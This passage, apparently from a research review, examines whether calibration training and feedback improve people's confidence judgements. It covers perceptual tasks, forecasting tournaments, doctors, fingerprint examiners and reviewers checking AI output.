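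To test whether the rise in confidence could have caused the improvement, the researchers simulated an upward shift in people's ratings from before training. As expected, the shift raised the calibration score, but it lowered efficiency, whereas both had risen in the real data. The timing also counts against a simple shift, because confidence jumped in the first training session and then stayed level, while efficiency climbed gradually over all eight.

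This answers the objection well for the brightness task, but it doesn't rule out every change in how people used the scale. Someone might at first rate the same feeling of doubt a 2 in one block and a 3 in the next, then later settle on one rating. Her ratings would become more informative even if she sensed her mistakes no better than before. Colleagues who relied on the ratings would still benefit, but the improvement might not last if she moved to work with a different scale.

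When Carpenter and colleagues examined efficiency by itself, they found almost no evidence either way on whether the gain had carried over to the memory task. Efficiency on that task had been high from the start, which left little room for improvement. The people who improved most on the brightness task also weren't the ones who improved most on the memory task. The claim of a "domain-general" improvement therefore rests on the calibration score, which could have improved just because people became more confident.

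The gain in efficiency also comes from a single experiment with 61 people, after 25 others dropped out. Carpenter and colleagues did not test how long the gain lasted.

### Telling people only whether they were right

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested whether simple outcome feedback can improve self-monitoring. In their first experiment, 443 people saw grids of letters for half a second each, judged whether each grid contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half the participants learned after each of 330 judgements whether they had been right. Everyone then did a similar task with red and blue circles, without feedback.

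Feedback did not make people better at the letter task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The feedback group scored 1.23 on the measure of self-monitoring and the other group scored 1.33, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data were about four times as likely if feedback had no effect as if it had one.

Feedback did change two kinds of bias. People became less inclined to favour one letter over the other, and their average confidence corresponded more closely to their ability. People who did better on the task tended to be more confident if they had received feedback (a correlation of 0.27), but there was no such relationship without it (0.01). The 1-to-4 confidence scale doesn't correspond to percentages, so this result can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

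Even these changes did not carry over to the task with red and blue circles, which was almost identical apart from the colours. In that task, the two groups no longer differed in either kind of bias.

In a second experiment, 75 people did the letter task for seven days, making 500 judgements a day. Haddara and Rahnev excluded 15 under rules set in advance. Among the remaining 60, they again found no sign that feedback improved self-monitoring, and the data favoured no improvement by more than eight to one. These participants each made 3,500 judgements, compared with 2,160 during Carpenter and colleagues' training, so a lack of practice doesn't explain why the two studies differ.

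The kind of feedback is a better explanation. Carpenter and colleagues gave their trained group points that depended on its confidence, while Haddara and Rahnev told people only whether their answers were right. Carpenter and colleagues' control group, which also received no feedback on its confidence, showed no clear gain in efficiency either. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how often feedback came. Isolating the cause would require comparing both kinds of feedback in one experiment.

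Haddara and Rahnev's result is the reverse of Baranski and Petrusic's 1994 finding that outcome feedback on difficult visual tasks improved discrimination but did not change calibration. Haddara and Rahnev's experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected even a fairly small improvement, so it is a strong reason not to rely on outcome feedback to improve self-monitoring. But both studies used visual judgements that take about a second, and a reviewer can learn more from rereading a document she misjudged than a participant could from a grid of letters.

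### What a trainer has to measure

A trainer can tell whether training has improved self-monitoring or only lowered confidence by testing reviewers on both easy and hard items. The trainer can use known-answer items (cases with an established correct verdict) and should sort them into easy and hard before the trainees see them, for example by using other reviewers' results. The tests before and after training need separate but comparable sets of items, and a randomly chosen control group should take both tests without the training. If overconfidence falls on the hard items while underconfidence grows on the easy ones, the training has mainly lowered confidence.

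He also has to measure discrimination within each set. One simple method is to pair every right verdict with every wrong one and calculate how often the reviewer was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means her confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and 100% means it separates them perfectly.

This method gives 62% for the reviewer in the scoring example, who gave 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence. If she changed the confidence stated at each level to match the share of those verdicts she got right, her calibration error on them would disappear, but the figure would still be 62%. It can rise only if she gets better at giving her right verdicts more confidence than her wrong ones.

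The figure can also rise because the work has become easier, so the trainer should check whether accuracy changed between the tests. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this problem by continuously adjusting the images, but a trainer can't do this with real documents. The trainer can only match the sets as closely as possible and compare the trained reviewers with the untrained ones.

One reviewer's results are weak evidence of whether training improves self-monitoring. In a test of 100 verdicts, chance typically shifts a reviewer's self-monitoring score by five or six percentage points, and it shifts the difference between two such tests by about eight. An apparent improvement from 62% to 70% could easily be chance. Averaging the change over 30 reviewers reduces the typical error to about one and a half points, which is small enough to detect a real improvement of five points.

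To learn whether the gain is general and lasting, the trainer should add a second kind of task that the reviewers have not practised, and repeat the tests on new items several months later. Those tests also need both easy and hard items. Otherwise, the trainer may credit the training with a success that came from the difficulty of the questions, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected of their own results.

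## Forecasters: training and practice on real events

Most of the training experiments lasted hours or weeks and used quiz questions, art slides or simple images. Forecasters put probabilities on real events, some for years, so their records give a better idea of whether good calibration lasts and how much it depends on training and practice.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns within a day whether it rained, and then makes another such forecast. Researchers often treat the profession as the model of good calibration, largely because of records that Murphy and Winkler published in 1977. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the average Brier score of those forecasts of next-day rain or snow as 0.13.

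That score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the climate. Where it rains one day in five, someone who forecast a 20% chance of rain every day would score 0.16 without any skill. The forecasters owe their reputation to their calibration curve, which lay close to the diagonal. Working as a forecaster doesn't guarantee such a curve, as the overestimates in Salt Lake City showed.

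In 1987 Gideon Keren published a similar result for bridge players. Before play begins in a hand of bridge, one pair commits to a contract, which is the number of rounds it must win. Keren asked players how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and the amateurs were overconfident.

Keren argued that feedback helps when the cases are related. A bridge player sees many hands under the same rules, so she can learn how often a contract that feels fairly safe succeeds. Someone answering general-knowledge questions learns nothing about the length of the Nile from finding out that absinthe is a liqueur. By this argument, a reviewer who checks only references from one AI system should learn more from her mistakes than one who moves between legal contracts, computer code and medical summaries.

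In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) review experiments that partly support Keren. In Keren's 1988 experiment, outcome feedback did not reduce overconfidence on unrelated general-knowledge questions. In a 1993 experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden, and overconfidence disappeared only in the group that received feedback.

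But feedback does not always help, even when the cases are related. Winman and Juslin also asked people which of two objects was heavier, and feedback did not change their underconfidence on that task. In 1996 Subbotin had people compare the sizes of European capitals or countries. Feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy comparisons but did not change overconfidence on the hard ones. Feedback did not help in Martin and Mandel's much larger experiments, which also used closely related questions.

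The bridge study also can't show whether practice made the experts well calibrated. Players who overestimate their chances commit to contracts they can't fulfil, lose, and may give up the game before they become experts. Keren compared two groups of players at one time. To separate practice from selection, he would have had to follow the same amateurs for years.

### An hour of training before a year of forecasts

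Forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015 provide better evidence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored them, and five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly chose which of them to train.

IARPA wrote questions with clear rules for settling them, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. It tried to avoid events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities as often as they liked. Each forecast stood until they changed it or the question closed.

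*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training, which took less than an hour. The first version taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, use historical trends, average several estimates, try statistical models, and watch for common biases. It also warned them about overconfidence and gave them a short calibration test, in which they stated their confidence and then learned how they had done.

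Looking up similar events gives a forecaster a starting point. Chang and colleagues apply this idea to the American intelligence assessments of 2002, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 26 of the world's 194 countries (13%) had such weapons, as did 3 of the 18 in the Middle East (17%). Specific evidence about Iraq could justify a much higher probability, but an analyst who began at 17% would have had to ask whether the evidence was strong enough for such a large increase.

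In the first year, another randomly chosen group instead received "scenario training," which taught people to question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. The researchers merged the two modules in the second year and added lessons on politics in the third. The table shows the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. Chang and colleagues used the doubled version of the score, so someone who gave 50% on every question with two possible answers would get 0.5.

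| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The trained groups did significantly better in all four years. The improvement was smaller in the last two years, even though the module was longer by then. This doesn't show that the longer version was worse, because the questions and many of the people had also changed.

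Random assignment makes these comparisons much stronger than the football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which relied on matching. They still have one weakness, because Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training led less committed volunteers to drop out, the trained people who remained would have been more committed, on average, than the untrained people they were compared with, and this difference would explain some of the gain.

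The study also can't establish which lessons worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used for a forecast. Forecasts based on similar past events had the best scores. Those based on a post-mortem of earlier forecasts had the worst, probably because people do post-mortems after making a mistake. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so better forecasters may have been more inclined to look up past events.

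### Did training change confidence or accuracy?

Moore and colleagues examined calibration in the first three years of the tournament, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions. They included everyone who had submitted at least one valid forecast. They measured confidence as the probability that a person gave to the outcome she considered most likely.

On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%.) That is much less than the nine points Juslin and colleagues found with ordinary quiz questions, or the 12 points that Philip Tetlock, one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, found among political experts in an earlier study.

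Much of the remaining overconfidence came from claims of certainty. People gave 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, the 16-point gap at 100% accounts for about 1.2 points of the average overconfidence, which is more than half of it. Forecasts of 100% were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened.

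The researchers had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, so there were four groups.

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut overconfidence by a little over two points whether people worked alone or in teams. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and one-third from better forecasts. The benefit lasted the whole forecasting year, which is surprising after a one-hour course. Moore and colleagues suggest that the scores forecasters kept receiving during the year may have helped them retain what they had learned.

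Lower confidence can't explain much of the improvement in the Brier score, although the training seems at first to have had the same effect as the commercial course, which mainly made intelligence analysts less sure. On the scale that Chang and colleagues used, being overconfident by 4.3 points at every level adds only about 0.004 to the score on a two-way question, and being overconfident by 2.0 points adds about 0.001. The difference is 0.003, while the trained groups improved by about 0.04 in the first year. Replacing every "100%" with 84% would have improved the score by only about another 0.004.

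Averages like these could hide larger individual errors that cancel each other out, and training doesn't seem to have removed such errors. Among people who worked alone, overconfidence varied about as much from person to person with training (a standard deviation of 9.7 points) as without it (9.4).

Most of the gain therefore probably came from better discrimination. Chang and colleagues also report this, citing an earlier analysis of the tournament. The tournament's lessons on finding similar cases and using statistics taught people how to do the task, as the art history lecture did. A trainer who copied only the warning about overconfidence would probably lose most of the benefit.

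### Practice, teams and selection

Years of forecasting did not noticeably improve calibration. Moore and colleagues found very similar calibration curves for people in their first, second and third years. The veterans looked no better even though poor forecasters might be expected to give up, which would improve the veterans' results without anyone having learned anything.

Chang and colleagues found no benefit from experience in the Brier scores either. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged 0.39. In the third, newcomers averaged 0.33 and veterans 0.36. The project had moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group of "superforecasters", which slightly lowered the standard of the remaining veterans, but this took too few people from each condition to hide a large improvement.

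Practice may have achieved so little because of the kind of feedback forecasters received. They saw their average Brier score and leaderboard position, which the researchers updated whenever a question closed. A forecaster could not have learned from either that her 100% forecasts were coming true only 84% of the time. The outcomes also arrived slowly, because questions stayed open for 114 days on average.

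Chang and colleagues do argue that one form of practice helped. People who made more forecasts per question had better scores, and trained people made more of them, for instance 4.27 per question in the third year compared with 1.90 for untrained people. In a statistical analysis, this explained part of the benefit of training in two of the four years. (Their discussion says three.)

Frequent updating hardly seems to count as practice, because it could improve a forecaster's score without teaching her anything about forecasting. The Brier score averaged the error over every day a question was open, so a forecaster who moved from 60% to 95% when news arrived scored better from that day on if the event happened. Updating often is a good habit for someone who forecasts elections, but it offers little to a reviewer who judges a finished document once.

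Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Team members were right more often than people who worked alone, by about two percentage points, and were slightly more confident. Untrained teams were less overconfident than untrained individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant. The teammates were strangers who exchanged reasons and criticism online and did not have to agree on a number. Moore and colleagues suspect that this protected them from the pressure to get along that often makes groups overconfident. Reviewers in the same department will usually know each other and may find it harder to disagree.

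Even the untrained volunteers were only 4.3 points overconfident when they worked alone, and a likely reason is that they were a select group. Nearly two-thirds had a postgraduate degree, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts for at most a few hundred dollars a year. Chang and colleagues found that people who scored higher on tests of numeracy and careful reasoning also forecast better in all four years. Self-ratings were far less useful, since people who called themselves experts on a question were not clearly more accurate or better calibrated.

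The tournament's rules may also have helped. Forecasters had to give each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%, so they couldn't consider one outcome and ignore the rest. They also knew the researchers would score them. Since all four groups followed the same rules, the study can't show how much difference the rules made.

The tournament complicates Keren's explanation of the bridge players. Its volunteers were well calibrated from the start without fast feedback on related cases, since the questions ranged from papal elections to nuclear tests and the outcomes often took months. Such feedback may still be a good way to become calibrated.

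Moore and colleagues compare their volunteer forecasters with the meteorologists, noting that the volunteers' Brier scores averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. This comparison makes the volunteers look too good, because by the last day it is often nearly certain from the news whether a government will fall before the deadline, while tomorrow's rain is still uncertain. The volunteers' calibration curve is better evidence of their skill.

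### Learning from inflation figures

Niu and Harvey tested how outcome feedback affects forecasts and forecasters' confidence in them. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country and asked them to forecast the next year's figure. People then stated how likely their forecast was to be within 20% of the true value.

In the first experiment, each person made forecasts for 20 countries. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten, and nobody received feedback on the last ten. The results below cover all 20 countries for the 87 people Niu and Harvey included in their analysis.

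| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of inflation | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| Average size of error, in either direction | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Average confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence | 24 points | 33 points |
| Brier score for confidence | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Feedback reduced people's tendency to overestimate inflation, but their forecasts were no more accurate because they also became more erratic. Niu and Harvey suggest that the outcomes showed inflation to be more volatile than people had assumed, and that people tried to imitate this volatility in later forecasts.

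The feedback group was less overconfident, largely because the other group got worse. In the first half, overconfidence was 24 points with feedback and 29 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the second half, it stayed at 24 with feedback and rose to 38 without it. People who practised without learning any outcomes became more confident but no more accurate. A reviewer who checks hundreds of AI outputs and rarely hears which verdicts were wrong is in a similar position.

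The benefit persisted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they expected to see the answer. But the second half followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day.

In a second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, Niu and Harvey gave feedback after every forecast, every second forecast or every fifth. Feedback again reduced overconfidence, but only by four or five points, and more frequent feedback did not reduce it further. People who received summaries of several forecasts were about five points more overconfident than those who received single outcomes.

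A reviewer can learn a general fact from one or two outcomes, and the participants here may have learned how narrow the range for a correct forecast was. If inflation in a country is 0.48%, for example, a forecast counts as correct only between about 0.38% and 0.58%. Forecasts in both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time, so people who had expected to succeed more than half the time had good reason to lower their confidence.

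The forecasters did not learn which countries were hard to forecast. They were much more overconfident about those countries, and feedback reduced overconfidence by about the same amount for easy and hard countries. Even with feedback, their Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by writing 50% every time or the score of about 0.19 they would have got by writing 25% every time.

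The inflation forecasts may also have been lower simply because people learned from feedback that inflation was mostly falling. It fell in 14 of the 20 countries in the year they had to predict. Niu and Harvey doubt this explanation because forecasts did not drift steadily downward as the outcomes accumulated. But if people need only one or two outcomes to learn a general fact, as the second experiment suggests, no steady drift would appear.

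### Practising alone

A forecaster without a trainer can keep a prediction log. She writes down a claim with a deadline, her probability and the rule for deciding whether it came true, and she adds the outcome later. After a hundred or more entries, she draws her calibration curve. Choosing the claims by a fixed routine, such as five every Monday, helps because logging only the predictions that interest her may produce an unusually hard or easy set.

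Software can score forecasts and provide the feedback. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, studied automated training that gives each person feedback on their own forecasts. They used it with people predicting baseball games, and then on a more controlled forecasting task. Real games are closer to what forecasters do, but a few upsets can distort a study's results, as they could have in the football study. A controlled task makes such distortion easier to rule out.

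A log should also record the type of question, because a single calibration curve for all questions can lead a forecaster to make the wrong correction. Suppose she gives 80% confidence to 40 predictions that she will meet her own deadlines and to 40 predictions about the news. She meets 24 of the deadlines (60%), and 34 of the news predictions come true (85%). Combined, 58 of the 80 come true, or about 73%.

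If she responds by writing 73% instead of 80%, she will still be overconfident about her deadlines and will become underconfident about the news. The separate figures show that only her deadline forecasts need correcting. If her 80% forecasts were calibrated, she would meet 24 or fewer of 40 deadlines less than 1% of the time, while getting 34 of 40 news predictions right would be an ordinary result.

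The main difficulty with a log is that collecting 40 predictions at one level of confidence could take a year. Niu and Harvey avoided this wait by using past events and hiding the details that would have identified them. If someone else prepares questions this way, a forecaster can work through a year's worth in an afternoon.

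## Doctors and forensic examiners: feedback on individual cases

Doctors who read X-rays and forensic examiners who compare fingerprints work much like reviewers of AI output. They judge one case at a time, and someone else acts on their verdict. Some cases are far harder than others, though they often don't look it. Unlike weather forecasters, these doctors and examiners may never find out whether they were right.

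The psychologist Ashley Meyer points out in *Bold and Wrong*, a CRICO podcast episode about overconfident diagnosis, that a doctor may diagnose a difficult patient, send him home and never hear what happened. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) write in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* that people often take hearing nothing as a sign that they were right.

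Forensic examiners usually get even less feedback, because in real casework nobody knows for certain whether the suspect left the print. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, describe the case of Ray Krone, who was sentenced to death for murder largely because two examiners testified that his teeth matched bite marks on the victim. One called it a "definite match". Krone spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

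Examiners who don't learn whether their judgements were right have little basis for estimating their error rates. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. Some called a false match impossible, while others thought half of match judgements could be wrong in fields like fingerprints. 79% could not name a source for their estimate.

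The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, quotes official advice that forensic experts should avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, wants courts to receive each verdict with an estimate of the probability that it is right. An examiner can't give a trustworthy estimate if she never learns whether her verdicts were right.

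### Confidence on easy and hard cases

In 2013 Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. CRICO describes one of the easier cases as involving a 60-year-old man with abdominal pain, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. One of the harder cases involved a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue and painful shoulders. The doctors received the information in four stages, from the patient's history to the decisive test results. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

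The doctors got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 7.2 out of 10 means 72%, their accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points and their confidence by eight. The harder cases may exaggerate the problem, since cases that 94% of doctors get wrong resemble trick questions. But *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern with less extreme cases. Across seven cases, the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. Participants were slightly more confident about the case that 35% got right than about one that 54% got right.

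The doctors in Meyer and Singh's study could ask for more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material before they saw the decisive results. More confident doctors asked for fewer tests. Harder cases led doctors to ask for more reference material but generally not for more tests or consultations. Singh told CRICO that doctors didn't seek help when they most needed it.

Low confidence went with asking for more tests, but doctors were hardly less confident on the cases they got wrong. Training that lowered their confidence on all cases might lead them to seek help more often, but on easy cases too. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence. The link may exist only because cautious doctors both doubt themselves more and order more tests.

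Two other studies suggest that doctors are poor at directing extra effort to the cases that need it. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an earlier experiment that Staal also led, junior doctors wanted to consult extra resources on 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* found that doctors used no more diagnostic resources on real patients whose diagnosis stayed vague than on others. The second finding is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence, since a doctor may reasonably stop testing when further tests are unlikely to help.

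A manager who expects reviewers to refer doubtful AI outputs to a senior colleague should therefore check what share of their wrong verdicts the reviewers referred.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Staal and colleagues recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished the experiment. The interns first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from the same five options: a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, a tumour, or nothing abnormal. After each X-ray, one group learned whether they had been right. (The researchers call this performance feedback, but most calibration researchers would call it outcome feedback.) Another group saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it, and a control group received no feedback. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

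Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, had 69 Dutch doctors in their first year of general practice training diagnose 12 written cases. About half of the doctors saw the correct diagnosis beside their own after each case. The study had no separate test afterwards, so its results come from the same 12 cases.

The table compares people who received feedback with those who did not. The interns' overconfidence figures are approximate because they come from reading 0-to-10 ratings as percentages, although the scale ran from "very not confident" to "very confident".

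| | Interns reading X-rays | Residents diagnosing written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Five, each appearing several times | Twelve, each appearing once |
| Share right without feedback | 49% | 42% |
| Share right with feedback | 65% (right or wrong only), 68% (with explanation) | 43% |
| Overconfidence without feedback | 8 points | 22 points |
| Overconfidence with feedback | −1 point (right or wrong only), −4 points (with explanation) | 15 points |

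Staal and colleagues conclude that both kinds of feedback improved calibration, but they used an unusual measure, R², which shows how closely interns' average confidence was related to their accuracy. It was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 when interns learned only whether they were right, and 0.19 with explanations. R² mainly shows whether the more accurate interns were also more confident. If every intern overstated her accuracy by the same 20 points, R² would still be 1. With only about 40 people in each group, differences of this size could also easily be due to chance. The fall in overconfidence is better evidence that calibration improved.

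Kuhn and colleagues found no significant effect on calibration, but their experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. The seven-point difference they found in overconfidence is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a reduction of about 17 points to an increase of about three.

They also looked separately at the cases that residents got right. On a scale where 0 means full confidence in a correct diagnosis and −1 means none, the feedback group averaged −0.35 and the control group −0.25. Kuhn and colleagues call this greater underconfidence, but even a perfectly calibrated doctor looks underconfident when only her correct answers count. When she says 70%, she is right seven times out of ten, and each of those seven counts as 30 points of underconfidence.

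The comparison does show that feedback made residents less sure of their correct diagnoses, with an average confidence of 5.9 out of 9, against 6.5 in the control group. Confidence in wrong diagnoses was nearly the same in both groups, at 5.1 and 5.3. Feedback seems to have narrowed the difference between residents' confidence in right and wrong answers, which is the opposite of what a trainer wants. Kuhn and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing that the main result was negative, so it needs repeating.

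### Why feedback helped the interns

Kuhn and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that the cases were hard, so feedback may have shown residents their mistakes and made them cautious about everything. They contrast this with a 2018 experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, in which the same kind of feedback improved doctors' calibration on easy cases. Those doctors may have learned that they were usually right and kept giving high ratings. The second explanation is that residents needed to know why a diagnosis was right to learn which signs should make them doubt themselves.

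Neither explanation accounts well for the difference between the two experiments. Without feedback, the interns got 49% right and the residents 42%, so the X-rays were not much easier, although the interns would have got 20% by guessing. As for feedback, interns who learned only whether they were right did almost as well as those who received explanations, and the residents learned more than the first group because they saw the correct diagnosis.

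A more likely explanation is that the interns saw the same five diagnoses repeatedly. An intern who missed fluid around a lung could look for it in the next X-ray, but learning that one patient's trembling hand was due to multiple sclerosis didn't help a resident diagnose the next patient's rash. This fits Keren's argument that feedback helps when cases are related. Researchers could test this explanation by giving residents several cases of each disease and seeing whether feedback then improved their accuracy and calibration.

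The interns' calibration improved because their accuracy rose. Accuracy was about 16 to 19 points higher in those who received feedback than in the control group, and average confidence was about six points higher. Without the larger gain in accuracy, the rise in confidence would have made them more overconfident. In Stone and Opel's art experiment, by contrast, a lecture raised confidence at least as much as accuracy. Feedback may have limited the rise in the interns' confidence because it kept showing them their mistakes.

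Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns became better at judging their own accuracy. On the two difficult X-rays in the test, interns across all three groups were right 40% of the time with an average confidence of 5.4 out of 10, so they were still overconfident. Feedback didn't visibly improve calibration on those two X-rays, but two are too few to draw a conclusion.

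Calibration gained in this way can disappear when the work changes. Suppose a reviewer says she is 80% sure of every verdict on AI-written summaries but is right only 65% of the time. A lesson on the system's most common mistakes raises her accuracy to 80%, and she now looks perfectly calibrated. Then her company switches to a system that makes different mistakes, and her accuracy drops back to 65% while she still says 80%. The lesson helped her catch more errors, but it didn't teach her to notice when she was more likely to be wrong. A trainer could detect this by testing her on kinds of error the lesson didn't cover.

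### Fingerprints with known wrong answers

An examiner normally compares a print from a crime scene with one from a suspect. In the "filler-control" method, the laboratory adds "fillers", which are prints from people it knows did not leave the crime-scene print, without telling the examiner which print is the suspect's. If she picks a filler, the laboratory can tell her immediately that she made a mistake. Supporters hoped that this feedback would reduce overconfidence.

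Rath and colleagues tested the idea on 347 undergraduates, and then on 105 forensic science students, almost none of whom had worked as fingerprint examiners. Everyone watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints, four of which matched the suspect's. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print among three similar-looking filler prints. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each judgement.

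The results below are for judgements that a print matched. The shares of correct judgements and the average confidence are calculated from the figures that Rath and colleagues report.

| | Suspect's print only | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: share right | 65% | 34% |
| Undergraduates: average confidence | 66% | 62% |
| Undergraduates: overconfidence | 1 point | 28 points |
| Forensic students: share right | 69% | 42% |
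| Forensic students: average confidence | 64% | 70% |
| Forensic students: overconfidence | −5 points | 28 points |

Fillers increased overconfidence in both experiments, because they made the task much harder while confidence hardly changed. The interns' accuracy, by contrast, rose to match their confidence. The figures leave out cases where someone picked a filler although the suspect's print matched. Counting these mistakes would probably make the measured overconfidence even greater.

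People who saw fillers picked one about half the time, so they learned of roughly four mistakes in eight judgements. In the 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, the results of just five questions made people more cautious. Feedback may have had some effect here too, but this experiment can't isolate it, because the people who received feedback also had the harder task. A fairer test would show everyone the fillers and tell only half the participants about their mistakes.

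Rath and colleagues also checked whether confidence became a better guide to accuracy over the eight judgements, and found no sign that it did. That analysis tests self-monitoring, so it could miss a general drop in confidence. Examiners also got no feedback when they matched an innocent suspect or overlooked a real match. In practice, a laboratory could not tell them about these errors because it wouldn't know of them.

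The method still has an advantage in court. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates wrongly matched his print 13% of the time with fillers and 36% without, because many of the mistaken matches fell on fillers instead. When they matched the suspect with more than 90% confidence, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. But they found only 38% of the real matches with fillers, compared with 68% without. The 28 points of overconfidence include choices of fillers, which a laboratory would discard at once, so a court can't use that figure to decide how far to discount a match with the suspect.

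Professional examiners might respond differently, partly because they can call a comparison inconclusive, an option the students did not have. Because of a programming error, the two groups also received slightly different instructions for rating confidence, though Rath and colleagues doubt this mattered.

### Test cases among real ones

Rath and colleagues point to another proposal, which nobody has yet tested. A go-between would give the examiner the real pair of prints and a separate mock pair with a known answer, without telling her which was which. She would get feedback on the mock pair, and the real comparison would be no harder.

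The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes test cases into its ordinary work, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff prepare samples and submit them as if they were real evidence. Most forensic laboratories rely on tests that examiners know to be tests, and the National Academies guide warns that these do not resemble realistic crime-scene samples. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares them to checks on a measuring instrument, because failing one reveals a problem but passing one does not rule out mistakes in the field.

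Hidden tests are more realistic, but they accumulate slowly. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that Houston's quality staff placed 376 prints in 144 test cases over two years. If a laboratory with ten examiners did the same, each would judge about 19 test prints a year and need more than five years to reach 100. The laboratory could pool everyone's results to learn how often its examiners are right when they say 95%, but an examiner could not learn from the pooled figure how far to adjust her own confidence.

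## Reviewers working with AI: how calibrated they are and what training changes

A reviewer of AI output has to judge how sure she is of her own view, and then how much weight to give it against the AI's. She may overrule correct answers if she is overconfident, or accept wrong ones if she is underconfident. Calibration training could therefore change the decisions she reaches with the AI as well as the confidence she states.

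### How well people judge their own checking

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at one German campus three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, because some people left and others joined. Each survey included four maths problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. People who used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

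Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest, which corresponds to 11 of the 23 people in the last wave. On the hardest problem, Hümmer and colleagues found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, which implies an average confidence of about 82%. People's confidence that they could prove a solution was also 13.8 points lower than their confidence that it was correct, so some of them apparently knew they were trusting answers they couldn't check.

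The comparison may exaggerate the ChatGPT users' overconfidence, because only they answered the confidence questions, while the accuracy figure seems to cover all 23 participants. Suppose 12 participants used ChatGPT and nine of them were right, while two of the other 11 were right. Accuracy would then be 48% for the whole group but 75% for the ChatGPT users, which is not far below a stated confidence of 82%.

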